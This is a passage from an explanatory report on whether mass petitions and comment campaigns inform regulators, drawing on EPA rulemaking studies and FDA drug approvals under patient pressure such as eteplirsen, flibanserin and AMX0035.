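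Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, worked out the conditions under which free messages can still carry information. To apply their reasoning to a product approval, suppose that an official will approve a product if it is at least 80% likely to be safe, while users, who also want the right decision but are less cautious, would be content with 50%. Each user knows only how the product has behaved for them, and signing a petition is free. A signature makes a difference only if the official is right at the 80% threshold, where the odds that the product is safe are 4 to 1.

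Suppose bad experiences are twice as common with an unsafe product as with a safe one. A user who has had one should lower the odds that the product is safe to 2 to 1, or 67%. That is still above 50%, so the user signs. Users with good experiences sign too, so the official learns almost nothing from the number of signatures. But if bad experiences are 15 times as common with an unsafe product, the odds fall to 4 to 15, or 21%, and users who have had one don't sign. The official can then learn a lot from the count. In this example, users with bad experiences stop signing once the ratio passes four. If users were as cautious as the official, even experiences that were only weak evidence would separate those who sign from those who don't.

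One-click messages can therefore carry information, but not when each user knows little or when users want approval on much weaker evidence than the official does. More signatures don't solve the problem. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, proved that if each person's information is too imprecise, a petition can't pool it, however many informed people there are. Ginzburg (2019), in *Slacktivism*, found that petitions that take little effort to sign can fail for the same reason. A car owner's experience is very imprecise about fatal crashes but may be quite precise about a car that keeps braking for no reason.

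When free signatures fail, Ekmekci and Lauermann find that requiring some effort can help, because people with good experiences will go to more trouble to sign than people with bad ones. But effort also attracts people who would act whatever they knew, including, in Lohmann's model, some extremists who want to manipulate the leader. Musk made his appeal at a shareholder meeting, so some of the owners who worked hardest on their letters may also have owned Tesla stock. *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann 1994) showed that campaigning that takes effort can even make the result of a later vote worse by adding noise. Effort also can't supply knowledge the sender lacks. Lyon and Maxwell's interest group is credible because it knows how harmful the project is, but an owner who spends a weekend on a letter still doesn't know the software's fatality rate.

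Users can learn more by sharing information with each other. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, by Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, reports laboratory and online experiments in which sharing information within groups changed who protested and led policymakers to better choices. A forum where car owners compare the junctions at which their cars went wrong could help a regulator in this way, but passing around a template could not, because members would be coordinating their messages without learning from each other.

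Companies ask their users only for support, so they miss most of the information those users have. Tesla, for example, could ask every owner whether the car had run a red light in the past month, which would take a single tap to answer. The RDW could learn more from the replies than from ten thousand letters of support, as long as Tesla also disclosed how many owners it had asked.

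## Testing whether mass comments change rules

In 2015 Gina McCarthy, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), defended a proposed rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects. She told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments and that 87.1% of them supported the rule. Campaigns, mostly by environmental groups, had produced about 90% of the comments, and the EPA soon adopted a rule of the kind those groups wanted. But the EPA had written the proposal, so the agency presumably meant to adopt it before anyone commented.

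### Why a match proves little

Suppose an agency adopts 80% of its proposals as drafted, whatever the public says. A group that always campaigned for the proposals would get its way 80% of the time, and one that always campaigned against them would get its way at most 20% of the time, but neither would have changed anything. Campaigns in favor are common. Brookings' *More than spam?*, a study by the political scientist Rachel Potter of EPA proposals from 2007 to 2014, found that 57% of campaigns asked the agency to adopt the rule as proposed.

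Sponsors also lobby in other ways at the same time. In the water case, the Natural Resources Defense Council sent a 69-page technical comment for itself and five other organizations, while their wider coalition mobilized nearly 944,000 comments. The EPA strengthened the rule a little, as they had asked, but the lawyers' arguments could explain that just as well as the number of comments could.

Other problems can make campaigns look weaker than they are. Advocacy groups run some campaigns to recruit members and donors, so they may campaign when they expect to lose. An agency that anticipates a campaign may adjust its draft before publishing it, and anyone comparing the draft with the final rule would miss this.

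In a good test, an organization that sponsors comment campaigns would lobby on twenty similar rules in its usual way and also run campaigns on ten of them, chosen at random. Sponsors have no reason to do this. Researchers can come closest by comparing the same organization's results with and without a campaign, after recording what it asked for, whether the agency already agreed, and how else it lobbied. They should examine the timing of the rule as well as its text, because a campaign might only speed up or delay a decision.

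### How the EPA treated 1,049 campaigns

In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied 22 EPA rules that were important enough for White House review, proposed in 2012 or later, and finished before President Obama left office. The rules attracted 1,049 mass comment campaigns, including 363 about one climate rule. For comparison, the researchers randomly sampled up to 20 comments per rule that companies and other organizations had filed themselves.

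The researchers counted how often the EPA cited each comment in its responses to public comments. They also compared each proposal with the final rule on five points: how many organizations it regulated, how many activities or substances it covered, how strict its limits were, when its deadlines fell, and how much monitoring and reporting it required. For each point, they checked whether the final rule was stricter, more lenient or unchanged, and whether the commenter had asked for that. Most campaign letters were too short and general to address each point, so the researchers recorded one overall request about the rule's substance and applied it to both coverage and limits.

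| | Campaigns | Organizations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| **EPA cited it at least once** | 81% | 79% |
| **Average number of citations** | 3 | 14 |
| **Average share of points on which the rule matched the request** | 26% | 42% |

The EPA evidently didn't ignore campaigns, but citing a comment doesn't mean the agency conceded anything, since agencies also cite comments they reject. The number of letters in a campaign had almost no correlation with citations or outcomes. Similarly, the number of signatures on Uber's petitions did not predict state ride-hailing laws.

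The gap between 26% and 42% seems to have more to do with who was asking, or what they wanted, than with whether they used a campaign. Industry filed 81% of the organizations' own comments, while environmental groups and their allies ran 68% of the campaigns. When industry ran a campaign, the final rule matched its requests on 39% of points, close to the 42% for organizations' own comments. For campaigns by environmental groups and their allies, the figure was 16%. Once the researchers accounted for the type of sponsor and the length of the comment, the remaining difference between campaigns and other comments could have been due to chance.

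The scoring also misses defensive victories. If environmentalists ask for a stricter limit, industry asks for a weaker one, and the EPA keeps the current limit, the environmental campaign counts as a failure even if it prevented the weaker limit.

### Judging the whole coalition

In the dissertation chapter *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments at all. The Sierra Club's digital staff write the form letters and its lawyers write the technical comments, both for the same purpose. Finding that the EPA cites the lawyers more often doesn't show whether the form letters made the lawyers more persuasive. The 1,049 campaigns also represent far fewer independent efforts, because an EPA rule rarely draws campaigns from more than two or three coalitions.

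Judge-Lord scored coalitions on how much they got of what they asked for. The sample combined 31 randomly selected rules that had attracted campaigns with 45 on which the same organizations had commented without a campaign. A coalition counted as running a campaign if it generated at least 100 form letters. Research assistants read each coalition's requests, compared the draft rule with the final one, and scored the coalition from −2, if the rule had moved the opposite way, to 2, if the coalition got most of what it wanted.

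Public-interest coalitions that ran campaigns scored about one point lower than those that didn't, after adjustment for the agency, the president, the coalition's size and whether it supported the proposal. Private-interest coalitions, mostly led by businesses, scored about 0.4 points higher with a campaign, but only 11 of them ran one, and the difference could easily be chance. When Judge-Lord compared the same organizations across different rules, public-interest groups again did worse with a campaign, but a campaign made almost no difference for private interests.

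The letters themselves probably did not do so much damage. Judge-Lord's explanation is that advocacy groups often "go down fighting", and many of the defeats were campaigns against the Trump administration's rules. Businesses have less reason to campaign unless they expect it to help. Agreeing with the agency from the start was the best predictor of success, associated with a gain of about 1.5 points.

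In the dissertation, the water coalition, with its 944,000 comments, got a score of 1. So did another environmental coalition, made up of three organizations that ran no campaign and wanted the EPA to stop accepting measurements of larger particles as a stand-in for fine ones. The rules differed in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that campaigns are useless, but it shows that we can learn little about a letter campaign from the outcome alone.

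The study could also have missed a real effect because its sample was small and its scores gave priority to changes in the text over changes in timing.

### What agencies act on

Agencies do change rules in response to comments. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* divided the comments on 12 economically important rules from seven agencies into 708 separate issues. The agencies made a change on 42% of them. They accepted 54% of requests to clarify the wording, 38% of requests for a substantive change, and only 14% of comments with a legal basis. Agencies were no more or less likely to make a change when several commenters had raised the same issue, although they wrote longer replies.

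Even these rates may overstate commenters' influence. Shapiro suggests that an agency might propose more than it wants so that it can appear responsive by later giving some of it up.

*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 264,709 comments on the rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of American financial regulation. It measured success by whether text from an organization's comments reappeared in the agency's explanation of the final rule. Wealthier organizations did better, apparently in large part because they could pay for legal and technical expertise, but organizations with more members did not. This suggests that a good engineering submission would help a technology company more than a long mailing list would. Reused text is an imperfect sign of influence because an agency can adopt a commenter's language in its explanation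 without changing the rule's requirements.

Mass letters rarely contain expertise. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research that found a "huge gap" between comments from well-resourced groups and those from individuals, who mostly sent mass comments that added little new information.

Industry's campaigns do somewhat better than those of advocacy groups. In the Brookings study, 45% of industry campaigns referred to a specific part of the proposed rule, compared with 25% of advocacy campaigns, which tended towards statements such as "I value clean air". Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry, and their campaigns were on average more than twice as large. *Where's the Spam?* (Balla et al., 2019) also found that industry's campaigns were more substantive.

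The people in those industry campaigns were often corn farmers, poultry producers and others whom the rules would affect, and who knew what a new restriction would cost them. Customers who want a product approved don't have comparable knowledge of its safety, so their letters may have more in common with the advocacy campaigns.

Adding substance to a form letter seems to achieve little. In Balla and colleagues' EPA data, a typical campaign was expected to receive two citations if its letter had 190 words and four if it had 1,273. A company with a detailed argument might as well submit it under its own name.

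Some industry campaigns are also hard to recognize. By Judge-Lord's count, the American Petroleum Institute ran form-letter campaigns on only 0.3% of the rules it lobbied on. But Webb (2025) reported in *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* that Energy Citizens, a group the institute funds, had helped hundreds of people write and rehearse comments. Dozens of people gave nearly identical comments at EPA and state hearings. Counting form letters would probably miss rehearsed speeches, just as counting emails would have missed the hosts Airbnb coached.

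### Comments are not votes

American law gives agencies a reason to give more weight to what comments say than to how many arrive. In *Vermont Yankee*, a 1978 case about nuclear power, the Supreme Court said that comments must meet a "threshold requirement of materiality" before an agency's failure to consider them becomes a legal problem. A million messages that say only "please approve this" would not meet that requirement, though one person's new evidence about a braking fault could.

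After several campaigns targeted one of its rules, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that a rough count of messages for and against might show how interested the public was, but that the law required it to base its decision on "the facts and the law in the rulemaking record as a whole".

In the published version of the EPA study, Balla and colleagues (2022) conclude that "legal imperatives trump political considerations" in how agencies respond. Their data fit that explanation but can't establish it, because the researchers didn't observe how officials made decisions.

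Critics think agencies sometimes take the principle too far. When the National Park Service proposed allowing jet skis on some of its waters, thousands of people objected to any access. The legal scholar Nina Mendelson found that the agency's final announcement never engaged with their objection. Whether jet skis belong in a national park is largely a question of values, and Congress often leaves such questions to agencies, so the number of people who objected was relevant.

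The law probably constrains career staff more than political appointees. Staff have to write the replies and assemble the record that a court would review, and a count of supporters adds little to that record. Appointees must also defend the decision to Congress, the White House and the press, and the count can be very useful for that. McCarthy used it this way, as did an EPA official who told a House committee in 2011 that more than 800,000 comments supported a clean air rule. About two-thirds of those comments came from campaigns. President Trump cited opposition from farmers and ranchers when he began repealing the water rule, which farm groups had campaigned against.

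In all three cases, the politicians were defending something they already wanted to do, so the comments may have helped them justify it without changing their minds. The Federal Communications Commission's 2014 net neutrality proposal is better evidence of influence. The commission, whose members are political appointees, proposed to let internet providers sell faster access, then changed course after campaigns opposed it. The political scientists Potter and Mark Richardson concluded that the commission had "capitulated to the demands" of the campaigns. But people study this case because the campaigners won, so it can't show how often campaigns succeed.

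### The route through elected officials

A campaign may influence an agency without persuading its staff. Under President George W. Bush, staff at the Federal Trade Commission proposed the Do Not Call rule, which would let people opt out of telemarketing calls. They expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. Thousands of people, encouraged by consumer groups, sent supportive comments. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response had "scared off" those allies, and the following year Congress passed a law confirming the commission's authority.

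The same route can work against an agency. When the commission proposed rules for funeral homes and used-car dealers, members of Congress quickly heard from the many undertakers and dealers in their districts and forced the commission to back down.

The statistical evidence for this route is weak. Members of Congress comment more often on rules that attract more mass comments, but the members and the commenters could both be reacting to the same controversy or news coverage. In Judge-Lord's data, private-interest coalitions that ran campaigns had about twice as many supporters in Congress as those that didn't. The difference was only about 20% for public-interest coalitions, and both estimates are very imprecise.

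It is also unclear whether support in Congress helped. The dissertation's *Conclusion* calls the number of congressional allies the "only clear predictor" of success that a coalition can control. But in the regression that tested this, each additional ally was associated with a gain of 0.008 points on a scale from −2 to 2, which is indistinguishable from zero. The Do Not Call case suggests that coalitions can succeed by this route, but the statistics are weaker evidence that they often do.

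Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, casts further doubt on it. He examined 255 comments from members of Congress on rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC was no more likely to cite the chairs of the committees that oversee it, or members of the majority party, than other members. A comment with twice as many pages was about 12 percentage points more likely to be cited.

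The SEC is unusually independent, so a department whose head the president can easily dismiss might respond differently. Citations also reveal little about private pressure, because a final rule will not mention that a committee chair telephoned the head of the agency or threatened its budget.

### One company's product

The finding most likely to apply to AI regulators is that the number of comments alone does little to persuade officials who have to justify a decision with evidence. It should hold at least as strongly for the approval of a single product, because a question about test results leaves less room for public preference than a general rule does. But the finding comes largely from agencies working under American law. The EPA also receives campaigns routinely and has a system for grouping identical letters, while an agency facing its first campaign may be more impressed or more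 annoyed.

Other findings apply less well to a company seeking approval, because it differs from most sponsors in these studies. Advocacy groups run most campaigns on rules, often to build support for later fights. A company usually campaigns because it wants this particular approval, so its results should look more like those of private interests. Judge-Lord suggests that private-interest campaigns might also persuade officials more because they are rarer and so more surprising, but the sample includes only 11 private-interest coalitions that ran campaigns, which is too few to tell.

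Product approvals may also draw less organized opposition than environmental rules. A major environmental rule usually has well-funded organizations on both sides that can hire lawyers and scientists. An application to approve one product may have no such opponents unless rivals, unions or safety groups get involved.

A company is also well placed to campaign through elected officials. Advocacy groups often ask for people's postal codes so they can forward each comment to the right legislator, but a company may already know where its users live. This advantage matters most where politicians share in the decision, as in the European vote on Tesla's software.

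Studies of rules mostly examine whether the wording changed. An applicant for approval may care more about getting a decision this year instead of next, with fewer tests and lighter conditions. A campaign could speed up an approval that was coming anyway, and comparing drafts with final rules would not reveal this effect.

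## Drug approvals decided under pressure from patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on one product at a time, and patients have pressed it for decades to approve the drugs they want. User campaigns are hardest to dismiss in drug cases, because the people writing may be dying. One case from 2016 is unusually well documented. Officials who disagreed about a drug for a fatal muscle disease gave their reasons, and complained about the pressure, in memos that the FDA later published.

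### How the FDA decides, and where patients come in

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends its trial results to the FDA, where doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists review them. The reviewers make a recommendation to an office director, who usually decides. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, drawn from adequate and well-controlled studies. According to *Center Director's Remarks* (Woodcock and Dunn, 2016), this generally means two convincing trials, though since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one trial backed by other evidence.

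In difficult cases the FDA asks a committee of outside experts to question both sides and vote in public, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. Daval and colleagues examined committee votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA approved nearly every drug its committees supported and about a third of those they opposed.

Drugs for serious diseases can also receive accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a protein level that stands in for the benefit patients care about. The drug's effect on that measurement must be "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real.

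Patients can take part at several points. They report their symptoms in trials, and a 2012 law requires the FDA to seek patients' views while companies are developing a drug. Patient representatives sit on advisory committees, and anyone can ask to speak at a committee's public hearing. Patients can also write to officials or to Congress. Only trials let reviewers compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't.

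### What AIDS activists changed

In October 1988, AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay on the ground like corpses beside mock tombstones, one reading "I got the placebo". The group ACT UP complained that testing a drug took eight to ten years, far longer than many people with AIDS could expect to live.

In 1987 the FDA wrote rules that gave some patients access to drugs still in trials. In 1990 it created a "parallel track" for people with HIV who couldn't join a trial, and in 1992 it set up accelerated approval. Drug companies and conservative think tanks were also calling for faster approvals, so AIDS activists don't deserve all the credit, but most accounts of these reforms mention them.

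The activists changed the rules for every drug for a serious disease, including drugs with no campaign behind them. They argued mainly about how much uncertainty a dying person should be allowed to accept, which is a question of values. The access programs also separated letting a patient take a drug from declaring that it works, two decisions that campaigns for a single drug tend to merge.

Some activists came to think that early approval had drawbacks. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve the HIV drug saquinavir early without a larger trial, because past early approvals had left patients and doctors unsure how well the drugs worked. Other AIDS groups disagreed strongly.

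### Eteplirsen and the 12 boys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one in 3,600 boys. Their muscles contain almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and most die of heart or lung failure before 40. In 2016 the United States had no approved drug aimed at the disease itself. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, causes cells to skip part of the dystrophin gene's instructions so that they can make a shortened form of the protein. It was designed for the roughly 13% of patients whose mutations might respond.

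Sarepta's main trial had 12 boys. For 24 weeks, four took a lower dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo. The drug had no effect on how far the boys could walk in six minutes, which was the main test of function. All 12 boys then took the drug, so the trial no longer had an untreated group.

A 2013 article on the trial reported that dystrophin-positive muscle fibers had risen to 23% of normal, and Sarepta claimed a remarkable effect in a press release. The figure counted every fiber with any dystrophin, however little. When researchers later measured the amount of protein with a better method, the boys averaged 0.93% of the normal level after 180 weeks of treatment. Officials on both sides of the later dispute came to regard the article's findings as unreliable. By then the publicity had raised families' hopes and created demand for the drug. It had also made it harder to find out whether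 the drug worked, since Sarepta maintained that a placebo-controlled trial was no longer feasible.

Sarepta therefore compared the boys taking its drug with untreated boys from past records. Brennan (2016) reported in *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug* that after four years, two of the treated boys had lost the ability to walk, compared with 10 of the 13 untreated boys.

How long a boy keeps walking depends partly on his care and on how hard he and his family try, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, showed the advisory committee an old review of trials of six treatments. In it, 44 of the 56 trials that used past patients for comparison favored the treatment, compared with 10 of the 50 randomized trials.

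His slides also described an operation from the 1990s in which surgeons used lasers to make channels in the heart muscle of patients with severe chest pain. The patients could exercise for much longer afterwards, and the improvement lasted a year, which seemed too long for a placebo effect. In a later trial of 298 patients, some of whom had a sham procedure, the laser made no difference.

More than a thousand people attended the committee's hearing on 25 April 2016, among them dozens of boys in wheelchairs. Fifty-two members of the public spoke, nearly all in favor of the drug. Families described boys regaining abilities, while the trial data showed them steadily getting worse. The families may well have been describing what they saw, but a parent can't see how the same boy would have done without the drug, and a good month is easier to notice than a slightly slower decline. Chiadi Onyike,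 a committee member, regretted that the study had not recorded the kinds of change the families described.

The committee voted 7 to 3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Its two patient representatives and consumer representative supported accelerated approval, while the other ten members voted 7 to 3 against it.

### Why a senior official overruled the staff

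Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, still thought approval was possible. In June she wrote to Sarepta asking for muscle samples from another ongoing study. If they showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin, she expected to approve the drug within four business days.

In 12 boys, 48 weeks of treatment raised dystrophin by an average of just 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level. Only one boy gained more than 1%. Everyone involved accepted that the increase was real, but they disagreed about whether so little of the protein would help anybody.

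Woodcock concluded in July that the increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. She argued that nobody had established a minimum useful amount, and that many older studies could not distinguish between levels below 10% of normal, where small differences might matter a great deal. Among the boys in the main trial who could still walk, those with more dystrophin had declined more slowly on one scale of movement. This evidence is weak because it comes from only a handful of boys, and Woodcock acknowledged that dystrophin levels did not correlate strongly with results on the six-minute walk test.

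Her more persuasive argument was about the mistake of rejecting a drug that works. She had told the committee that the FDA often gives little thought to this mistake, and that patients suffer most of the harm from it. The disease was fatal, the drug seemed fairly safe and more trials would follow.

Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have made the decision, appealed to the FDA's commissioner. In *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016), he called the drug at this dose "a scientifically elegant placebo". He thought dystrophin would have to reach about 10% of normal to help patients, according to BioPharma Dive. He also argued that an ineffective drug would do harm. Many boys received their weekly infusions through implanted catheters, which can cause serious infections. Some might stop taking steroids, which doctors believe slow the disease, and families might refuse to enter trials of better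 drugs.

Unger proposed a compromise between approval and refusal. In monkeys, raising the dose from 40 to 320 milligrams per kilogram had increased the drug's intended effect in thigh muscle from 0.6% to 8.2%, so the boys were probably getting too little. Sarepta could randomly assign boys in its current study to the existing dose or a much larger one, for example weekly or daily infusions. Everyone in the study would get the drug, so no family would risk a placebo. Other boys could receive it at cost while the study ran. The plan would have met the families' most urgent request and produced the missing evidence, though insurers might have refused to pay and Sarepta would have earned far less.

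Sarepta's finances played a part in the decision. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) records that Woodcock told an internal review board that the company "needed to be capitalized" and would otherwise lack the money to keep studying the drug. That may have been true, but it has no bearing on whether a trace of dystrophin helps patients walk.

The board, chaired by acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, found that Woodcock had considered the evidence and given Unger a fair chance to put his case. But it was troubled that she had announced her intention to approve the drug before seeing even drafts of the staff's reviews, because most of the staff then saw no point in arguing. Borio personally thought the data were inadequate. The board encouraged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or appoint a panel of experts.

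Califf deferred to Woodcock. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he said he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved. In a later speech, also reported by Pink Sheet, he said he did not want a political appointee interfering in a drug approval. The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016. Its announcement, quoted by RAPS, cited a "statistically significant increase in dystrophin production". This means the increase was unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be far too small to matter.

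Califf's principle normally protects scientific reviewers from politics. In this case it protected a decision that Unger feared the public would attribute to politics.

### How far the pressure mattered

Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval but remained opposed. Woodcock also directed reviewers to join her in between six and twelve meetings with patient groups, often attended by boys and their parents. One reviewer, who asked to remain anonymous, called the meetings "intense" and "intimidating". This reviewer and Unger told Borio's board that Woodcock seemed focused on pressure from patient groups and Congress.

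Woodcock said she had been leaning towards approval as early as 2014. If so, the emails and testimony of 2016 came too late to change her mind. She had become involved because of public interest in the 2013 article, encouragement from the commissioner at the time, and her long-held belief that the staff were too conservative about early approvals. Families' earlier enthusiasm had still helped to change who made the decision, by bringing the case to an official with the power and inclination to overrule the staff.

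Sarepta, the drug's maker, also applied pressure. Citeline's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often* describes released emails in which company officials complained directly to Woodcock about the review and begged for approval.

The June letter is the best evidence that something other than the data decided the outcome. Woodcock had asked for a meaningful increase in dystrophin, received one that she found disappointing, and approved the drug anyway. She may have believed that small amounts mattered, as her memo argues. But the letter set no minimum, so almost any increase could have met it. If she had named a figure in June, outsiders could now check whether she kept to it.

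There is still a good case for the approval. A boy with no other treatment may reasonably try a fairly safe drug even if it probably won't work. If a wrongful approval does a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good, the formula gives an approval threshold of only 20%. Unger in effect answered that the harm extends well beyond the boys who take the drug, to future trials and to the standard for every other rare disease. Sarepta also priced the drug at about $300,000 per patient per year, most of which other people would pay.

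A 20% chance of benefit is also hard to describe as "reasonably likely", which is the legal standard. Families who thought this standard too strict for fatal diseases had a serious argument, but it was an argument for changing the law, as the AIDS activists had sought to change the FDA's rules.

### The trial that was supposed to settle it

Fortune (2016) quoted Woodcock as saying the FDA was eager to learn more from the trial Sarepta had to run after approval. Her memo also mentioned a planned randomized trial of a related compound, which could help show whether more dystrophin meant more benefit.

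That trial, called ESSENCE, took nine years. It tested golodirsen and casimersen, two Sarepta drugs that work like eteplirsen but are meant for boys with other mutations. The FDA had also approved both early. The trial's main test was how fast the boys could climb four steps. After 96 weeks, boys taking the drugs were not significantly faster than boys on placebo, Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy told families in *Sarepta Announces Completion of ESSENCE Trial for Exon 45 & 53 Skipping* (2025). *Two of Sarepta's DMD drugs fail to meet primary endpoint in confirmatory* (Beaney, 2025) reports a difference of 0.05 steps per second.

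Sarepta blamed the pandemic. Duchenne UK relayed the company's account that 43% of participants affected by COVID-19 had missed consecutive doses, and that the drugs slowed the disease meaningfully when the analysis excluded everyone whose participation overlapped with the pandemic. Missed doses could well hide a real effect, but excluding people from the analysis of a randomized trial is risky, especially if the company chooses whom to exclude after seeing the results. Sarepta had also replaced the trial's main test, originally the six-minute walk, just under a year before the results, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial*.

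The company then asked the FDA to give both drugs full approval. According to Sarepta Therapeutics (2026), the agency had agreed by August 2026 to review the applications, which rest on ESSENCE, published evidence from ordinary use and the drugs' safety record. The dispute resembles the one in 2016, except that Sarepta now devotes much of its case to explaining away a randomized trial. Evidence from ordinary use has the weakness that Temple described to the committee ten years earlier, since treated and untreated boys may differ in many ways besides the drug. The FDA would help most by publishing whether Sarepta had planned the pandemic analysis before anyone knew who had received the drug.

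Eteplirsen still has only accelerated approval, and its label carries a warning that continued approval may depend on confirmatory trials. A later study treated 79 boys, but the EU Clinical Trials Register lists it as neither randomized nor blinded, so it can do little to resolve the original argument. Sarepta's three drugs of this type brought in $230.6 million in the second quarter of 2026.

Placebo trials remained possible after eteplirsen's approval, so one of Unger's fears has not been fully borne out. NeurologyLive (2025) described a trial of a newer drug, z-rostudirsen, in 32 boys with mutations that eteplirsen also targets, eight of whom were assigned to a placebo. After six months, the boys on the new drug had dystrophin at 5.46% of normal, compared with three parts in a thousand for eteplirsen. The laboratories measured dystrophin differently, but that is unlikely to explain so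 wide a gap. If the newer drug turns out to help boys walk for longer, the staff will have been right to hold out for a bigger effect. Nobody can tell how much sooner such a drug might have arrived if the FDA had refused eteplirsen, or whether investors would have backed it at all.

### Flibanserin and AMX0035

The FDA rejected flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, in 2010 and again in 2013. In 2014 a campaign called Even the Score, partly funded by the drug's maker, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, accused the agency of sexism. The campaign claimed that the FDA had approved 26 drugs for men's sexual problems and none for women's. It reached 26 by counting many versions of testosterone as separate drugs, and none of the 26 was approved for low desire.

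An advisory committee voted 18 to 6 to approve flibanserin with safety conditions, and the FDA approved it in August 2015. Within days a larger company agreed to buy the drug's maker, Sprout, for about $1 billion. Researchers who later pooled eight trials with about 5,900 women found that the drug produced roughly one extra satisfying sexual event every two months, along with more dizziness and sleepiness.

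Brennan took the approval as a sign that the FDA was giving more weight to patients' opinions. Sprout had also submitted new safety studies, so the campaign may not have been decisive. Women with the condition are the best judges of whether such a small benefit is worth the side effects, and the FDA was right to ask them. A slogan about 26 drugs for men was not evidence of their views.

Patients had far more at stake with AMX0035, a drug for ALS, a disease that paralyzes people and usually kills them within a few years. In a trial with 137 participants, those taking the drug declined somewhat more slowly over 24 weeks. In March 2022 an FDA advisory committee voted 6 to 4 that this wasn't enough evidence that the drug worked. Patients kept campaigning, and the drug's maker, Amylyx, submitted further analyses. The FDA called the committee back in September, and it voted 7 to 2 in favor. The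 FDA gave the drug full approval the same month.

A trial with 664 participants was already under way. At the second hearing, an Amylyx executive promised to withdraw the drug if that trial failed. The trial failed in March 2024, and the company announced the withdrawal in April.

The failure doesn't prove that pressure distorted the 2022 decision. A regulator who approves drugs that are 60% likely to work will be wrong about 40% of them, and that may be a reasonable risk for people who would die before the larger trial had results. Unlike eteplirsen, AMX0035 had a large placebo-controlled trial in progress, and its maker had publicly promised what it would do if the trial failed. The trial and the promise limited how long a mistake could last. But the promise was voluntary, and a company with more to lose might have broken it.

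### Approval speed and industry money

Well-known cases like these can't show how often pressure matters. Daniel Carpenter's model predicts that organized demand speeds up approval, and he tested this on 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Approval came faster when the disease received more media coverage and when the richest organization representing its patients was wealthier. The number of patient groups also mattered, but its effect was not proportional.

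These are correlations. A disease that kills many people attracts journalists and donors, and it also gives the FDA good reason to hurry whether or not anyone is campaigning. Carpenter measured how long reviews took, so his results don't show whether the quicker decisions were worse. The data end before the FDA built most of its present channels for hearing from patients.

Companies often help fund the pressure from patients. In a survey that Rose and colleagues published in 2017, 67% of American patient organizations reported receiving money from industry, and about 12% got more than half their income from it. Roughly 8% said they had felt pressure to conform to a corporate donor's interests. The real share could be higher, because a third of the organizations did not respond and few would want to admit to such pressure. McCoy and colleagues studied 104 of the largest groups and found that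 at least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies.

The people who testify often have such ties too. Abola and Prasad examined 103 public speakers at FDA hearings on cancer drugs between 2009 and 2014, and about 30% reported a financial connection, such as paid travel. The true share is probably higher, because the FDA encourages speakers to disclose these connections but does not require it.

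When a drug company pays a mother's airfare to a hearing, the payment may not affect what she says. It matters more because it helps determine who attends, and the company has no reason to fly in parents who saw no change. An official who hears from 52 speakers should therefore ask how many families used the drug and who invited the ones who spoke.

### Evidence that patients can supply

Researchers can find out what patients want without relying on those who turn up at hearings. In a preference study, they ask a representative sample of patients to choose between imaginary treatments with different benefits and risks, and infer from the choices how much risk patients would accept for a given benefit. FDA guidance from 2016 lets makers of medical devices submit such studies as scientific evidence.

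The FDA had used its own survey of patients the year before, when it approved an implant that reduces appetite in people with obesity. The main trial's goal was for patients with a working implant to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than patients with an inactive one, but the difference was only 8.5 points. The FDA approved the device partly because the survey had found that many patients would accept the surgical risks for about that much weight loss.

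In a similar study before the eteplirsen hearing, 119 caregivers of boys with Duchenne were willing to accept serious risks for a treatment that slowed the loss of muscle strength, even if it did not extend the child's life. Their preferences help a regulator set the approval threshold, but they are not evidence that the drug works, which was the point in dispute over eteplirsen.

Patients can sometimes produce that evidence too. People with type 1 diabetes must keep adjusting their insulin, and about ten years ago many of them owned a glucose sensor and an insulin pump that could not communicate. Under the slogan "We are not waiting", some of them wrote software that connected the two and adjusted the dose automatically, and gave it away. Researchers followed 558 new users of one such program, Loop, for six months. The share of time their blood sugar spent in the healthy range rose from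 67% to 73%.

That study had no comparison group, but a randomized trial of a similar program in New Zealand did. Among its 97 participants, those using the software spent 14 percentage points more of their time in the healthy range than the comparison group, a difference of over three hours a day. The nonprofit Tidepool developed a version of Loop for official review, and the FDA cleared it in January 2023.

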